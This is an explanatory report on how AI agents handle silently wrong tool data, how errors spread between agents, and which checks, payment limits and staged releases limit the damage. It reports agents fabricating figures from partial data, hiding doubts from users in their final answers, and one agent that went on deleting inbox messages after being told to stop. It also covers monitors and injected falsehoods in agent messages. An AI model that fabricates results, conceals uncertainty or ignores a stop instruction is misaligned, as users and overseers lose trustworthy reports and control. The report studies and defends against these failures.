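These percentages can't be ranked against each other because some measure task success and others measure how often the agent adopts the planted value, and an agent can fail a task without adopting it. Results also vary by model. On ToxicBench's numerical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 99% to 78% on average, while GPT-5.4-mini fell from 99% to 49%. A company can't infer its own agent's rate from these figures, especially if it uses a newer model.

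### Which errors get through

Agents missed some kinds of error much more often than others. The percentages below are from Zhang and colleagues, and the invoice examples are invented.

| Kind of error | Invoice example | Noticed | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | "Hardware" instead of "valves" | 10% | 14% |
| Neighbouring category | "Pumps" instead of "valves" | 12% | 20% |
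| Number in a neighbouring range | $14.20 instead of $12.40 | 34% | 22% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | "Amount billed" instead of "amount due" | 23% | 31% |
| Wrong detail about the right thing | 60 days to pay instead of 30 | 27% | 48% |
| Similar but wrong thing | A supplier with nearly the same name | 26% | 51% |

Each row covers only 17 to 40 cases, so small differences mean little. The low rates for categories are the easiest to explain, because a wrong category is noticeable only in context. In one run, the researchers changed the category of an article a user had read from finance to pets. GLM-5.2 checked his other viewing, found comedy and everyday life but nothing about finance, and treated the lack of finance as evidence that the pets category was right. The user had asked about a battery manufacturer's shares and ways to earn money with AI, but GLM-5.2 recommended cat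 litter.

Models noticed errors near the start of a run more often than later ones, but completed fewer of the tasks with early errors (31%, compared with 40% for late errors). An early error can do more harm because more steps follow it. The evidence for this pattern is thin, since only 13 of the 167 cases had a late error.

Absurd errors do less damage than plausible ones, but they aren't harmless. Yang and colleagues planted wrong answers to a question about Germany's chancellor: the name of a former chancellor, an invented name or the number 11. Across all such questions, average adoption was 68.0% for plausible answers, 36.9% for invented ones and 12.6% for unrelated ones. A company that tests its agent only with obvious typing errors will therefore overestimate how well it notices wrong data.

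Missing data can be as misleading as wrong data. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, the worst fault was a tool return that looked complete but contained only part of the data. It led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system refused permission. Partial data accounted for less than a sixth of the runs but about a third of the fabrications. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had added up only the half of the rows that it received.

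The researchers then kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for a plain statement that the data was unavailable. This is better evidence that what the tool returns causes the fabrication, because the first comparison mixed faults in different tools.

### From doubt to a corrected answer

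An agent that suspects an error may still fail to correct it. Zhang and colleagues counted an error as noticed only if the agent named a problem in its reasoning and then took some action. In 58% of those runs, the latest value from the affected tool was still wrong, because agents often consulted something else instead of repeating the original query.

Agents repeated that query in 147 of the 1,575 usable runs with a silent error, or about 9%. Among runs in which the agent noticed a problem, 66% succeeded if it repeated the query and 39% if it didn't. Agents chose when to repeat the query, so part of that gap may be because they did so in easier cases.

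The query returned the correct value in 87 of the 147 runs, but some agents later stopped using it. In one run, Qwen3.6-35B had to find the last viewer comment in a period of a live broadcast, and the planted error shifted that period by 140 seconds. The model recovered the right times and fetched the right comments. But when another tool returned nothing, the model made up a ten-minute period and picked the wrong comment.

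Agents rarely tell the user about the doubts they express in their reasoning. Yang and colleagues examined runs with the code tool in which Qwen3-235B, in its reasoning mode, had given the planted wrong answer. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful explanation of a model's answer, but it mentioned a conflict in 96% of those runs and the correct value in 64%. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a search or code error contained a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which gave warnings unusually often, the figure was 1.5%.

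One comparison suggests that models trust data more when it comes from a tool. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers they received from the code tool, but only 1.8% when a user supplied the same output in a message. The two situations differed in other ways, including whether the model had a tool to call, so the label "tool" may not explain the whole gap. The comparison found no such difference for search results.

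Checking again can make a wrong answer look better supported. Tao and Yin ran 1,572 trials in which later tool results could also be wrong. In 101 of them, the agent checked again and still adopted the planted value. In 78 of those, every relevant check returned altered data, so the agent wasn't ignoring good evidence.

A smaller experiment isolated this effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 retried 24 questions it had first answered incorrectly, with two attempts at each. When the second query returned correct data, it got 47 of 48 answers right by reviewing its earlier work and 48 of 48 by starting afresh. When the second query returned the same wrong value, it got 0 of 48 right with either method. The underlying rows were still correct and available, so the agent could have caught a wrong average by dividing a total by a count, but it never successfully queried anything else in those runs.

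### Which remedies helped

Telling an agent that tool results may be wrong changes its behaviour more than its success rate. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 81 cases with Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. They added a step called State Checker, which instructed the model to treat every tool result as possibly unreliable and to consider verifying it before use. All three models noticed more errors and repeated more queries, with GLM-5.2 more than tripling its rate of repeated queries. Gains in task success were modest, and Claude Opus 4.8 had none. With 81 cases and success rates of around one-third, each rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so a small gain could be chance.

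The prompts that Yang and colleagues tried had similarly limited effects. Telling the model to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered adoption from 75% to 70% for search and from 40% to 30% for code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. Telling it to compare results with its own knowledge lowered search adoption to 68%, but also lowered accuracy on correct search results from 94% to 91%. This second prompt is probably a poor choice for an enterprise agent, since a language model's own knowledge doesn't include a supplier's bank account.

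Labelling search results as having low reliability also reduced adoption to 70%, but someone must first know which results to label, and nobody knows that about a silent error. Further training helped little. The largest reduction, 4.7 points, came from training one model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that resisted the error.

Simply rerunning the agent worked surprisingly well on ToxicBench. With one altered tool return, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89% of tasks. When Tao and Yin ran it again on the same question without showing it the first answer, and kept the second result, it succeeded on 100%. When they instead gave the second run the first answer and asked it to verify that answer, it succeeded on 90%, or 97% with a longer checklist of things to verify.

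The second attempt succeeded largely because the error was gone by then. Retrying would not help with a wrong bank account in the supplier table, and it raised the average time per task from 17 to 36 seconds. It is still a useful control, because a company should check whether running the agent twice does as well before crediting a verification prompt with an improvement.

Kaynar and colleagues tried outside supervision. Their Monitor uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to watch the run after an error message appears. Ordinary code then looks for the final answer's main figures in the tool returns and recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise. Finally, the model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one it received.

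The Monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the last model-based check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%, so the code accounted for much of the improvement in final answers. On partial data, the full Monitor only reduced fabrication from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never intervened in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, because no error message appeared. A total calculated from only half the rows also passes the code's test, since it matches the rows the agent received.

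An instruction never to invent data had the same weakness. It lowered fabrication overall to 13.7% but left it at about 40% for partial data, where the agent did not detect that anything was missing. Removing written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%.

Agents do better when they receive specific evidence of a fault and permission not to answer. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), software warned agents about tool results that had failed a check, but 70.1% of the answers after a warning were still wrong. Allowing the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, although the rate for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. Allowing that answer without evidence of a fault had no effect. When the software withheld the suspicious value, 1.7% of answers were wrong. Planted-error tests should therefore accept "I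 can't determine this" as a good answer when the agent has no way to find the right value.

### When the system of record is wrong

The main limit of these experiments is that they usually put the wrong value in a tool return or in the history of the run and leave the source correct. In RITE, repeating the recorded query returns the true value, but if a clerk has typed another firm's account into the supplier table, every repeat returns the same wrong account. Tao and Yin acknowledge that none of the 133 tasks in their original collection allowed a check against an independent source. So the recovery rates in these studies probably overstate how often agents would recover from errors in a system of record.

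RITE also contains no outdated values. Zhang and colleagues defined them as a type of error but left them out because an agent can't recognise an old value without earlier evidence or a date, and their cases included neither. This is a serious gap for companies, whose addresses, prices and bank accounts change often.

Other tests do supply dates. *AgentCheck* (2026) gave five agents a figure from India's 2011 census and asked for the current population. Three reported the old figure as current, and two read the year beside it and gave a newer one. Every agent did worst on the category of outdated, contradictory, irrelevant and empty data. The best agent handled 29 of the 40 cases in that category, and one based on Llama handled 13.

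*Era by Eon* (2026) more closely simulates a company whose records disagree. In one task, two customer databases list different amounts for the same deal, and the agent must work out which amount the sales forecast uses. The records contain the evidence, such as a field that names the system of record or a line that gives a price's expiration date. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) similarly keeps old values beside their replacements, among 7,140 records from 30 simulated projects.

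Few tests introduce errors into the source data. *Schemas That Hold* (2026) describes a system that loads scientific tables into a database. Its developers made nine copies of their data with one error in each. The loading checks set aside 200 values when a row was duplicated and 184 when a sample's identifier was deleted. Both errors break a rule that software can test, but a wrong bank account number in the right format would not break any such rule.

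An agent may fail to notice wrong data even when it has access to evidence of the problem. In *DataTrace* (2026), three existing agent systems failed to locate faults in source data. Those that could open a list of reported incidents didn't, even when it contained a relevant user complaint. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so current agents may do better.

A company can test this case by changing the row in a copy of the supplier table, so that every query returns the wrong account. It should leave the correct account in a signed contract or dated letter that the agent can open. For a realistic mix of errors, the company could start with its own past corrections and add cases from *SARC-DQ* (2026), which lists eight classes of faulty evidence, including contradictions between sources and duplicate records with conflicting terms. If the agent can't reach any evidence of the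 correct value, it can't pass, and the test instead measures whether a payment limit or a human reviewer stops the error.

The test should also include the action the agent takes on the data. Zhang and colleagues disabled the steps that would have changed real systems, and *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) covers only questions that leave the database unchanged. A test of an invoice agent needs a dummy payment tool that records the account and the amount, so that the tester can see whom the agent would have paid as well as what it would have reported.

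### How many errors to plant

A small test can't show that an agent is safe, even if the agent gets a perfect score. The formula for an error-free run, (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance that an agent adopts none of n planted errors, where p is now its true adoption rate. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of adopting none of 100 errors is 0.97^100, or just under 5%. A tester who sees no adoptions in 100 can therefore rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. This limit is approximately 3 divided by n, so ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 planted errors with no adoptions.

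| Errors planted | Errors adopted | Highest plausible adoption rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |

In some groups of about 40 numerical tasks, Tao and Yin's software detected no case of an agent adopting an error without any check. They note, by the same reasoning, that the true rate could still be around 7%.

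Given the adoption rates in these studies, an agent will probably adopt many of the errors in a first test. If it adopts 40 of 100, the true rate is likely between about 30% and 50%. Comparing two versions of an agent takes more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the adoption rate from 40% to 30%, a company would need roughly 350 errors for each version, or fewer if it gave both versions the same cases.

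The calculation assumes independent cases, but test cases often resemble one another. For example, ToxicBench's 118 tasks come from 87 templates and 30 data files. If m cases share a template and their results have a correlation of ρ, then n cases carry about as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a test of 100 errors, five made from each of 20 suppliers, is equivalent to about 33 independent cases. A perfect score would then rule out only miss rates above roughly 9%. Running the same case ten times shows how much the agent's behaviour varies, but it doesn't replace ten different cases.

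The result also applies only to the kinds of error and work in the test. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* found that a model's failure rate varied widely across seven categories of work. A company that needs to rule out failure rates above 1% for both bank details and prices should plant about 300 errors of each kind.

The adoption rate can then go into the loss estimate. Suppose 6 of the manufacturer's 1,200 daily invoices depend on a wrong record. If the agent adopts 40% of such errors, it makes more than two wrong payments a day. An agent that adopted none of 100 planted errors in testing could still have a true adoption rate of up to 3%, which would mean one wrong payment every five or six days.

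## Following an error from step to step and agent to agent

An agent that accepts a wrong value may copy it into a note, a message or a database, where a later step or another agent finds it without its source. How far the error spreads depends on whether anything along the way contradicts it and whether someone finds and removes every copy.

### Where a wrong value persists

Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent reads a payment term of 60 days in an old email, but the term in the supplier's contract is 30 days. The 60-day term first enters the run's working context, the accumulated text that every later step receives.

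If that text grows too long, the software may have a model replace the older part with a summary. The summary might keep "payment term: 60 days" but leave out the email. The agent would then have no sign that the figure came from a weak source unless it reopened the email. The other routes in the table carry the value beyond the agent's own run.

| Where the value is | Who or what reads it next | What removes it |
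|---|---|---|
| Working context | Later steps of the same run | The end of the run |
| Summary | Later steps, without the original text | The end of the run, unless the software saves the summary |
| Long-term memory (notes saved for future runs) | Later runs of the same agent | Someone deletes the note |
| Message to another agent | The receiving agent, which may have no access to the source | The end of that agent's run, if it saved nothing |
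| Shared database | Any agent, script or employee that queries it | Someone corrects the row and everything copied from it |

### A write-back loop in one supplier record

An agent that writes to a table it also reads can later treat its own mistake as evidence. In this invented example, the manufacturer buys from two firms with nearly the same name, Brandt Fittings GmbH and Brandt Fittings Ltd. At the start, the supplier table correctly lists bank account A for the GmbH and account B for the Ltd.

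| Run | What the agent reads | What it does | GmbH's row afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An invoice from the Ltd showing account B, which it matches to the GmbH's row | Pays B, changes the row, and saves a note that Brandt has changed banks | Account B |
| 2 | An invoice from the GmbH showing account A; the row and the note both give B | Treats A as outdated and pays B | Account B, one more payment completed |
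| 3 | Another invoice from the GmbH | Pays B again | Account B, two more payments completed |
| – | The GmbH complains | An employee corrects the row | Account A |
| 4 | An invoice and a row that both show A, and the note that Brandt has changed banks | Restores B and pays it | Account B |

The first payment reaches the right firm, so nobody complains. By the third run, the row, the note and the payment history all support account B, but all three come from one mistaken match. Anyone who counted them as separate confirmations would become more confident with every wrong payment.

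The employee's correction fails because it fixes only one of the copies. If the row had recorded its source, in this case an invoice from the Ltd, the employee could have traced the change to run 1 and looked for whatever else that run had saved. The company could also prevent this loop by barring the agent that pays invoices from changing the bank details it checks them against.

### A threshold for spread between agents

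Agents working on a single task can spread an error to one another through their messages. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. It follows one false claim and defines s_i(t) as the probability that agent i's output in round t states the claim or depends on it. Coverage is the average of s_i(t) over all agents.

Two numbers drive the model. Transmission, β, is the probability that a message containing the falsehood makes the agent that reads it adopt the falsehood in the next round. Correction, δ, is the share of adoption that disappears each round, for instance because an agent checks a source. The update rule is:

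s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

The first term is existing adoption that survives correction, and the second is new adoption. Π multiplies over every agent j whose output agent i reads, and the square bracket is the chance that at least one of those outputs passes on the falsehood.

While adoption is still rare, the bracket is close to β times the sum of the s_j(t). Each round then multiplies adoption by about 1 − δ + β × ρ(A), so the falsehood spreads if β × ρ(A) is greater than δ.

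The matrix A is a grid of ones and zeros that shows which agent reads which, and ρ(A) is its largest eigenvalue. If each agent starts with a number and, in every round, replaces it with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads, the total eventually grows by a factor of ρ(A) per round. When four agents all read each other, each adds up three numbers, so ρ(A) is 3. When the four form a line and each reads its immediate neighbours, the end agents read one agent and the middle agents read two, and ρ(A) is about 1.62.

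The next table uses invented values of 0.3 for β and 0.5 for δ.

| How four agents are connected | ρ(A) | β × ρ(A) | Compared with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All read each other | 3 | 0.90 | Above |
| One central agent exchanges messages with three others | 1.73 | 0.52 | Just above |
| Two-way line | 1.62 | 0.49 | Just below |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0 | Below |

Above the threshold, a falsehood spreads but doesn't necessarily reach every agent. If all four agents read each other and each starts with a 1% chance of having adopted the falsehood, the full equation puts that chance at about 5% after five rounds. It levels off at about 38%, where correction balances new adoption. In the two-way line, the chance falls by only about 1.5% of its current value each round, so it would take nearly 50 rounds to halve. A team that finished in five rounds would still have almost all of its initial error.

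### Why one-way chains break the rule

Many business processes run in one direction. For example, one agent reads an invoice, the next matches it to an order, another pays it and a fourth updates the accounts. In such a chain, the numbers in the adding exercise move along and drop off the end, so ρ(A) is zero. The threshold then implies that even the slightest correction should stop an error from growing.

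Xie and colleagues tested a one-way chain of five agents, and coverage reached 92% even though the chain was below the threshold. Their fitted values were 0.92 for β and 0.005 for δ, but ρ(A) is zero for a one-way chain, so β × ρ(A) was also zero. They don't discuss this conflict, although they describe the criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

The mathematics is sound, but ρ(A) describes growth over many rounds, and an error can do damage by passing along a chain just once. If each of four links has a 92% chance of passing the error on, the chance that the last agent adopts it after a single pass is 0.92^4, or about 72%. For a company with a one-way process, multiplying the link probabilities is more useful than calculating ρ(A).

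The full equation's close match to the chain is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers chose the two numbers for each layout to fit four points on a curve averaged over 20 trials. The "falsehood" was a meaningless codeword that gave the agents nothing to correct, so these trials provide little evidence about how quickly agents would drop a wrong fact. When the researchers fitted the equation to runs with actual falsehoods, it was typically off by about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 for the codeword.

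### How far planted falsehoods spread

Xie and colleagues then tested six software frameworks for building teams of agents. In one experiment, they put a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source into the instructions of the agent that started the work. Every agent ended up using the notice in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in the sixth, LangChain. Several of the teams included an agent to review the others' work, but these reviewers did not reliably stop the notice from spreading.

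Models treat their instructions as authoritative, so this experiment is more like a company giving an agent an outdated payment policy than giving it a table with a wrong row.

The result was very different when the researchers inserted a plainly stated falsehood into ordinary messages between agents analysing data, solving mathematics problems or looking up school science facts. In almost all of the 18 combinations of framework and task, the falsehood appeared in the final result in few runs or none. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it appeared in 47% of runs. Disguising the falsehoods raised the rate to between 77% and 100% in five frameworks, and to between 32% and 52% in CrewAI, so the frameworks' resistance to plain falsehoods offers little protection against a deliberate attack.

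The two experiments don't isolate the effect of placing a falsehood in the instructions, because they used different falsehoods, and one counted the agents that used the falsehood while the other counted final results. Still, the same frameworks spread one falsehood to nearly every agent and mostly dropped another, so the way agents are connected can't fully explain the difference.

How far an error spreads depends on which agent adopts it first. In two frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, a central agent assigned work to the others and collected their results. A falsehood that started with the central agent reached all agents in both frameworks. One that started with a worker reached 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI, because it could spread only if the central agent accepted it. A company with limited time for checking should therefore start with its central agent.

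Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work proceeds. When they intervened at step 2, the agents had produced an average of one round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds at step 6. Someone would have to review all of that work, but the experiment didn't measure how difficult it was to repair, and a longer delay would leave more contaminated work almost by definition.

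### Detecting a falsehood without removing it

The same researchers built a defence that sits between the agents and leaves their connections unchanged. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has confirmed. It releases claims that the record supports. If the record contradicts a claim, the defence holds the message and returns it to the sender for rewriting. If the defence can't settle a claim, it labels the claim as uncertain or, in its stricter settings, checks it against outside evidence.

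The researchers removed parts of the defence to see which ones mattered. Without any defence, 2.2% of runs ended free of the falsehood. When the software still looked for false claims but no longer blocked them or sent messages back, the figure was 3.1%, though these runs used nearly five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies pay for). The false claim stayed in the text that the next agents read, so they kept using it. In the Brandt example, an alert about account B would be just as useless if the row and the note stayed unchanged.

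The full defence kept the falsehood out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strictly it checked. Asking each agent to review its own message kept it out in 32%. These are averages, and some results were lower. For example, the fastest setting in LangGraph succeeded in 58% of runs against one kind of disguised falsehood. The strictest setting used about 4.5 times as many tokens as self-review for each usable result.

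Blocking can also disrupt the agents' work. Another method, which judged whole messages and replaced unsafe ones with a placeholder, kept the falsehood out of 79% of runs, but only 11% produced a result that was both usable and free of the falsehood.

The threshold also failed in the other direction in the defended runs. In two frameworks, β × ρ(A) was still slightly above δ with the defence on, so the rule predicted growth. Yet coverage ended at only 4% to 18%, compared with about 80% without the defence. The falsehood probably spread too slowly to get far before the work finished.

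The defence needs a trustworthy source to check claims against, and the researchers built a knowledge base to serve as one in their tests. If a company used its supplier table instead, the defence would confirm account B and block the correct account.

### Adding up the routes through a workflow

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present REPA, a model that avoids the problem with one-way chains. They run the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and a language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the runs. From these scores they estimate how strongly a difference in an agent's input changes its output. REPA then multiplies the effects along each route from the error to the final answer and adds the results. If agents reply to each other, it treats every reply as a new step, so it doesn't need a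 long-run growth rate.

In a simplified, invented example, each agent passes on 60% of the error it receives. Two agents in a row reduce an error to 36% of its original size. But if the first agent's error reaches two agents side by side, and another agent adds their results, the total is 120%, so the workflow amplifies the error even though each of the two agents weakens it. REPA uses grids of numbers instead of single percentages because it follows four kinds of error, such as false facts and departures from the source, and one kind can turn into another.

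The researchers tested six ways of organising agents, including a sequence, a vote and a debate, with three Qwen models on questions that require facts from several documents. When every agent that read the shared input received the same factual error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, probably because the other agents still had the correct text and could outweigh the one that didn't.

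Agents working on the same task can all repeat an error because they rely on the same bad data. If the agents that match, approve and pay an invoice all query the same faulty supplier table, their agreement adds no evidence that the supplier's account is right.

REPA was fairly good at predicting which conditions would pass on more error. The correlation between predicted and measured rankings was 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 means perfect agreement. A simpler method that related the planted error directly to the final answer reached 0.36 to 0.58. REPA was much less accurate about the size of the effect. Its average miss was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26. The scoring also wasn't fully blind, because the scoring model received information about the planted error, with an instruction not to use it as evidence.

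REPA can also suggest where to intervene. Yu and colleagues disabled one or two agents in a workflow and let each repair method restore only one. Accuracy was about 17% with the agents disabled, 31% after REPA chose which to restore, and 32% in the intact system. However, the disabled agents produced an obvious placeholder instead of an answer, so the test doesn't show that REPA could find an agent that had passed on a plausible but wrong bank account.

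### Errors that shrink along a chain

Some evidence suggests that later agents remove more errors than they add. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models take turns answering questions on topics from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model read the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new version. They split the answers into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements made up by a model.

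In the chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. From one answer to the next, the models corrected 35% of the tracked claims, weakened another 19%, worsened 7%, and left 21% unchanged.

Part of the improvement came from deleting claims. The models deleted 11% of the claims, and in another 4% they damaged or removed a correct claim. Factual accuracy, scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. An agent could improve its hallucination score in the same way by removing a disputed discount from an invoice summary, and the supplier would then receive the wrong amount.

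The main runs also don't show that being later in the chain caused the improvement. Llama-3-70B's average score matches the average for third answers to six decimal places, and GPT-5.3's matches the average for first answers just as closely, so GPT-5.3 almost certainly always went first and Llama always third. The score might have fallen simply because Llama makes fewer unsupported statements.

A separate comparison of chains with the models in different orders supports this suspicion. Chains that ended with Llama had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338. Jamshidi and colleagues interpret some chains that began with Llama as cases where later rewriting increased hallucination. They don't report the starting scores for these chains, so the size of any increase is unknown. They also describe experiments with planted errors and with chains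 of five and seven agents, but report no results from them.

### Amplification and correction in business workflows

Warnings about teams of agents often suggest that errors naturally grow as they pass from one agent to the next. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that cognitive limitations "become cascading hallucinations" when agents interact. They also warn that agents may reinforce each other's errors, and that agents built on similar models may fail on the same inputs.

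These things can happen, but the experiments don't show that they always do. In *From Spark to Fire*, most plainly stated falsehoods didn't reach the final result, and in the REPA tests, an error given to one agent usually did little damage. Errors spread much further when they entered through an agent's instructions, started with a central agent or reached every agent at once. In the last case, no agent has to amplify the error, because all of them start with it.

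Question-answering tests probably overstate how well agents would correct errors in company records, because a model may recognise a false statement about photosynthesis from its training, but not a wrong bank account. The tasks closest to office work in these studies are the data analyses in *From Spark to Fire*, where agents had to load a file from a remote address. Yu and colleagues leave workflows that use tools to future research.

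None of the three sets of experiments measured a loop like the one in the Brandt example, where an agent changes a record and later runs rely on it. Their results therefore describe how errors spread within a task, but don't give a rate for spread from one week to the next.

Business software can also stop errors that would pass unchecked between agents in conversation. A payment program that rejects any invoice whose supplier number differs from the one on the order will do so however convincing the agents' messages are. In the Brandt example, this rule could have stopped run 1 if the order carried the Ltd's own number.

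Reid and colleagues describe a typical workflow in which an agent that processes new employees must coordinate with others that set up computer access and payroll. A company could test such a workflow by planting wrong start dates in the first agent's output. If 80 of 100 wrong dates reached the payroll agent and 60 of those ended up in the payroll database, the first step would have passed on 80% of the errors and the second 75% of those it received. The company should then correct the original dates and run the process again to see how many of the 60 payroll entries are still wrong.

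## Choosing data checks, action limits and human review

A company that knows how often its agent adopts wrong values still has to stop the wrong payments. It can use software to check data before the agent uses it, limit what the agent can do, and have an employee review the payments where a mistake would cost the most. Each of these safeguards misses some errors, and in recent experiments people approved many actions they should have stopped.

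### Checks on the data

Instructing a model to doubt its tool results, as State Checker did, helped only modestly. Running the checks as ordinary code between the agent and the payment tool is safer because the model can't skip them. The table lists five checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | An account number with two digits swapped, which fails the built-in check digits | Another firm's valid account number |
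| Age of the record | A bank account that nobody has confirmed for nine years | A price list that someone updated yesterday with prices per box |
| Business rules across fields | A scan of an invoice that the agent has already paid, with the same supplier, number and amount | The price per box, because quantity times price still equals the payment |
| Agreement with a second independent source | The price per box, if the signed contract gives a price per item | A forged letter about a new bank account, if a clerk used it to update both the table and the contract file |
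| Provenance | Brandt Fittings GmbH's new account, which came from an invoice sent by Brandt Fittings Ltd | A sum before tax that the agent pays as the total, because it does come from the right invoice |

The first three checks use data the company already has. The age check needs some care because many tables store only the time of the last edit, so correcting a supplier's phone number would make a nine-year-old bank account look new. Checking a second source takes more work because someone has to make the contracts searchable. Tracking provenance usually takes the most work because every system that copies a value must also copy its history.

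Caviston argues in *Why AI agent governance must start with enterprise data* that this history is essential because an agent shouldn't give a decades-old archive the same authority as a current system of record. He runs Archive360, which sells archiving software, and offers no measurements, but the Brandt case supports his point.

A failed check should hold the payment, not just raise a warning, but holds also delay some valid payments and give staff more to review. If each of the five checks wrongly stops 2% of good invoices, independently of the others, they will hold about 115 of the manufacturer's 1,200 invoices a day. A clerk who spends two minutes on each would need nearly four hours. Running a new check on last year's invoices first will show how many false alarms to expect.

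### Why a second query is not independent evidence

Suppose 1% of the bank accounts in the supplier table are wrong, and 1% of those in the contract archive are wrong for unrelated reasons. The chance that both are wrong for a given supplier is one in 10,000, and even then they would rarely show the same wrong account, so if the two sources agree, the account is almost certainly right.

A second query to the supplier table reads the same row, so the chance of a wrong account remains 1%. The second query can only reveal a temporary fault, such as a garbled tool return.

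Some copies are harder to recognise. A reporting database may look like a separate system but load its data from the supplier table every night. Even partial copying makes it much more likely that both sources are wrong. If staff filled in 20% of the archive's accounts from the table, that chance rises to 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 0.2%, which is about 20 times the figure for independent sources.

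Before relying on a second source, the company should find out how that source gets its values. For a change of bank account, a good check is to call the supplier at the number in the original contract rather than the one on the new invoice.

### Limits per payment, per day and per supplier

An action limit caps the damage from errors that pass every data check. The limit has to be part of the software that makes payments, because an agent may not follow a written instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told her agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

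Which payments a limit adds together matters as much as the size of the limit. In the pricing example, suppose the 36 affected invoices all come from one supplier, and the agent pays $900 on each instead of $500. A limit of $5,000 per payment never triggers. If the manufacturer pays $1.08 million a day in total, the $14,400 excess is 1.3% of that, which is easily lost in normal variation. But the supplier's daily bill rises from $18,000 to $32,400, an increase of 80%.

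The table compares this error with the earlier example of a supplier who sends two $5,000 invoices a day and whose bank account on file is wrong.

| Limit | Pricing error | Wrong bank account |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 per payment | Doesn't trigger | Doesn't trigger, because no payment exceeds $5,000 |
| $1.3 million per day | Doesn't trigger | Doesn't trigger, because the total is unchanged |
| 50% above the supplier's usual day | Triggers after 30 payments, when the company has overpaid $12,000 | Doesn't trigger, because the supplier's total is unchanged |
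| $1,000 to any new account until someone confirms it | Doesn't trigger | Triggers on the first payment |

The supplier limit works better if the company collects each day's payments and checks the totals before sending any, because it can then catch the pricing error before losing money. However, some suppliers bill unevenly, so a limit based on an average day would keep stopping legitimate payments. The company could instead base the limit on the supplier's largest normal day or on open orders.

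An upper limit can't detect payments that are too small, such as those that leave out tax, so the company also needs a lower one. An error that adds 2% to every supplier's bill would still pass all four limits in the table. The company can also limit the number of actions that move no money. If the agent normally changes two suppliers' bank details a day, a tenth change in one day warrants a phone call.

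### Trial runs and staged release

A new agent should start where its mistakes have no effect. In a trial run, it reads the day's real invoices but has only a dummy payment tool, while clerks pay the invoices as usual. The company compares the payments the agent attempted with those the clerks made. Next, the agent might write drafts for a person to approve, which is as far as Microsoft's payables agent goes. After that, it could pay a few suppliers by itself, and then more.

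At 5% of invoices, the pricing error would cost about $720 a day instead of $14,400, assuming it affected the same share of payments. But employees might take longer to notice it because there would be fewer wrong payments.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, describe a similar four-stage path, from an agent that only recommends to one that works independently within set policies. They say an agent should move up based on demonstrated reliability, but they don't specify how much reliability is enough or test the stages on a working system.

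There is some evidence that companies do release agents this way. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or in a pilot. One team's agent could read production systems and write bug reports, but couldn't change anything. Other teams tested an agent's changes in an isolated copy before applying them. Teams often released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and an expert was nearby.

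Trial runs can miss important faults. The comparison will show no error if the clerks and the agent use the same wrong supplier table. A trial wouldn't reveal the Brandt loop either, because the agent changes no records during a trial. The pricing error began with an update to the price list, so a trial the month before would not have caught it.

The company should therefore repeat the trial after a major change to the data, the instructions or the model. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents' workflows.

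### What a person should approve

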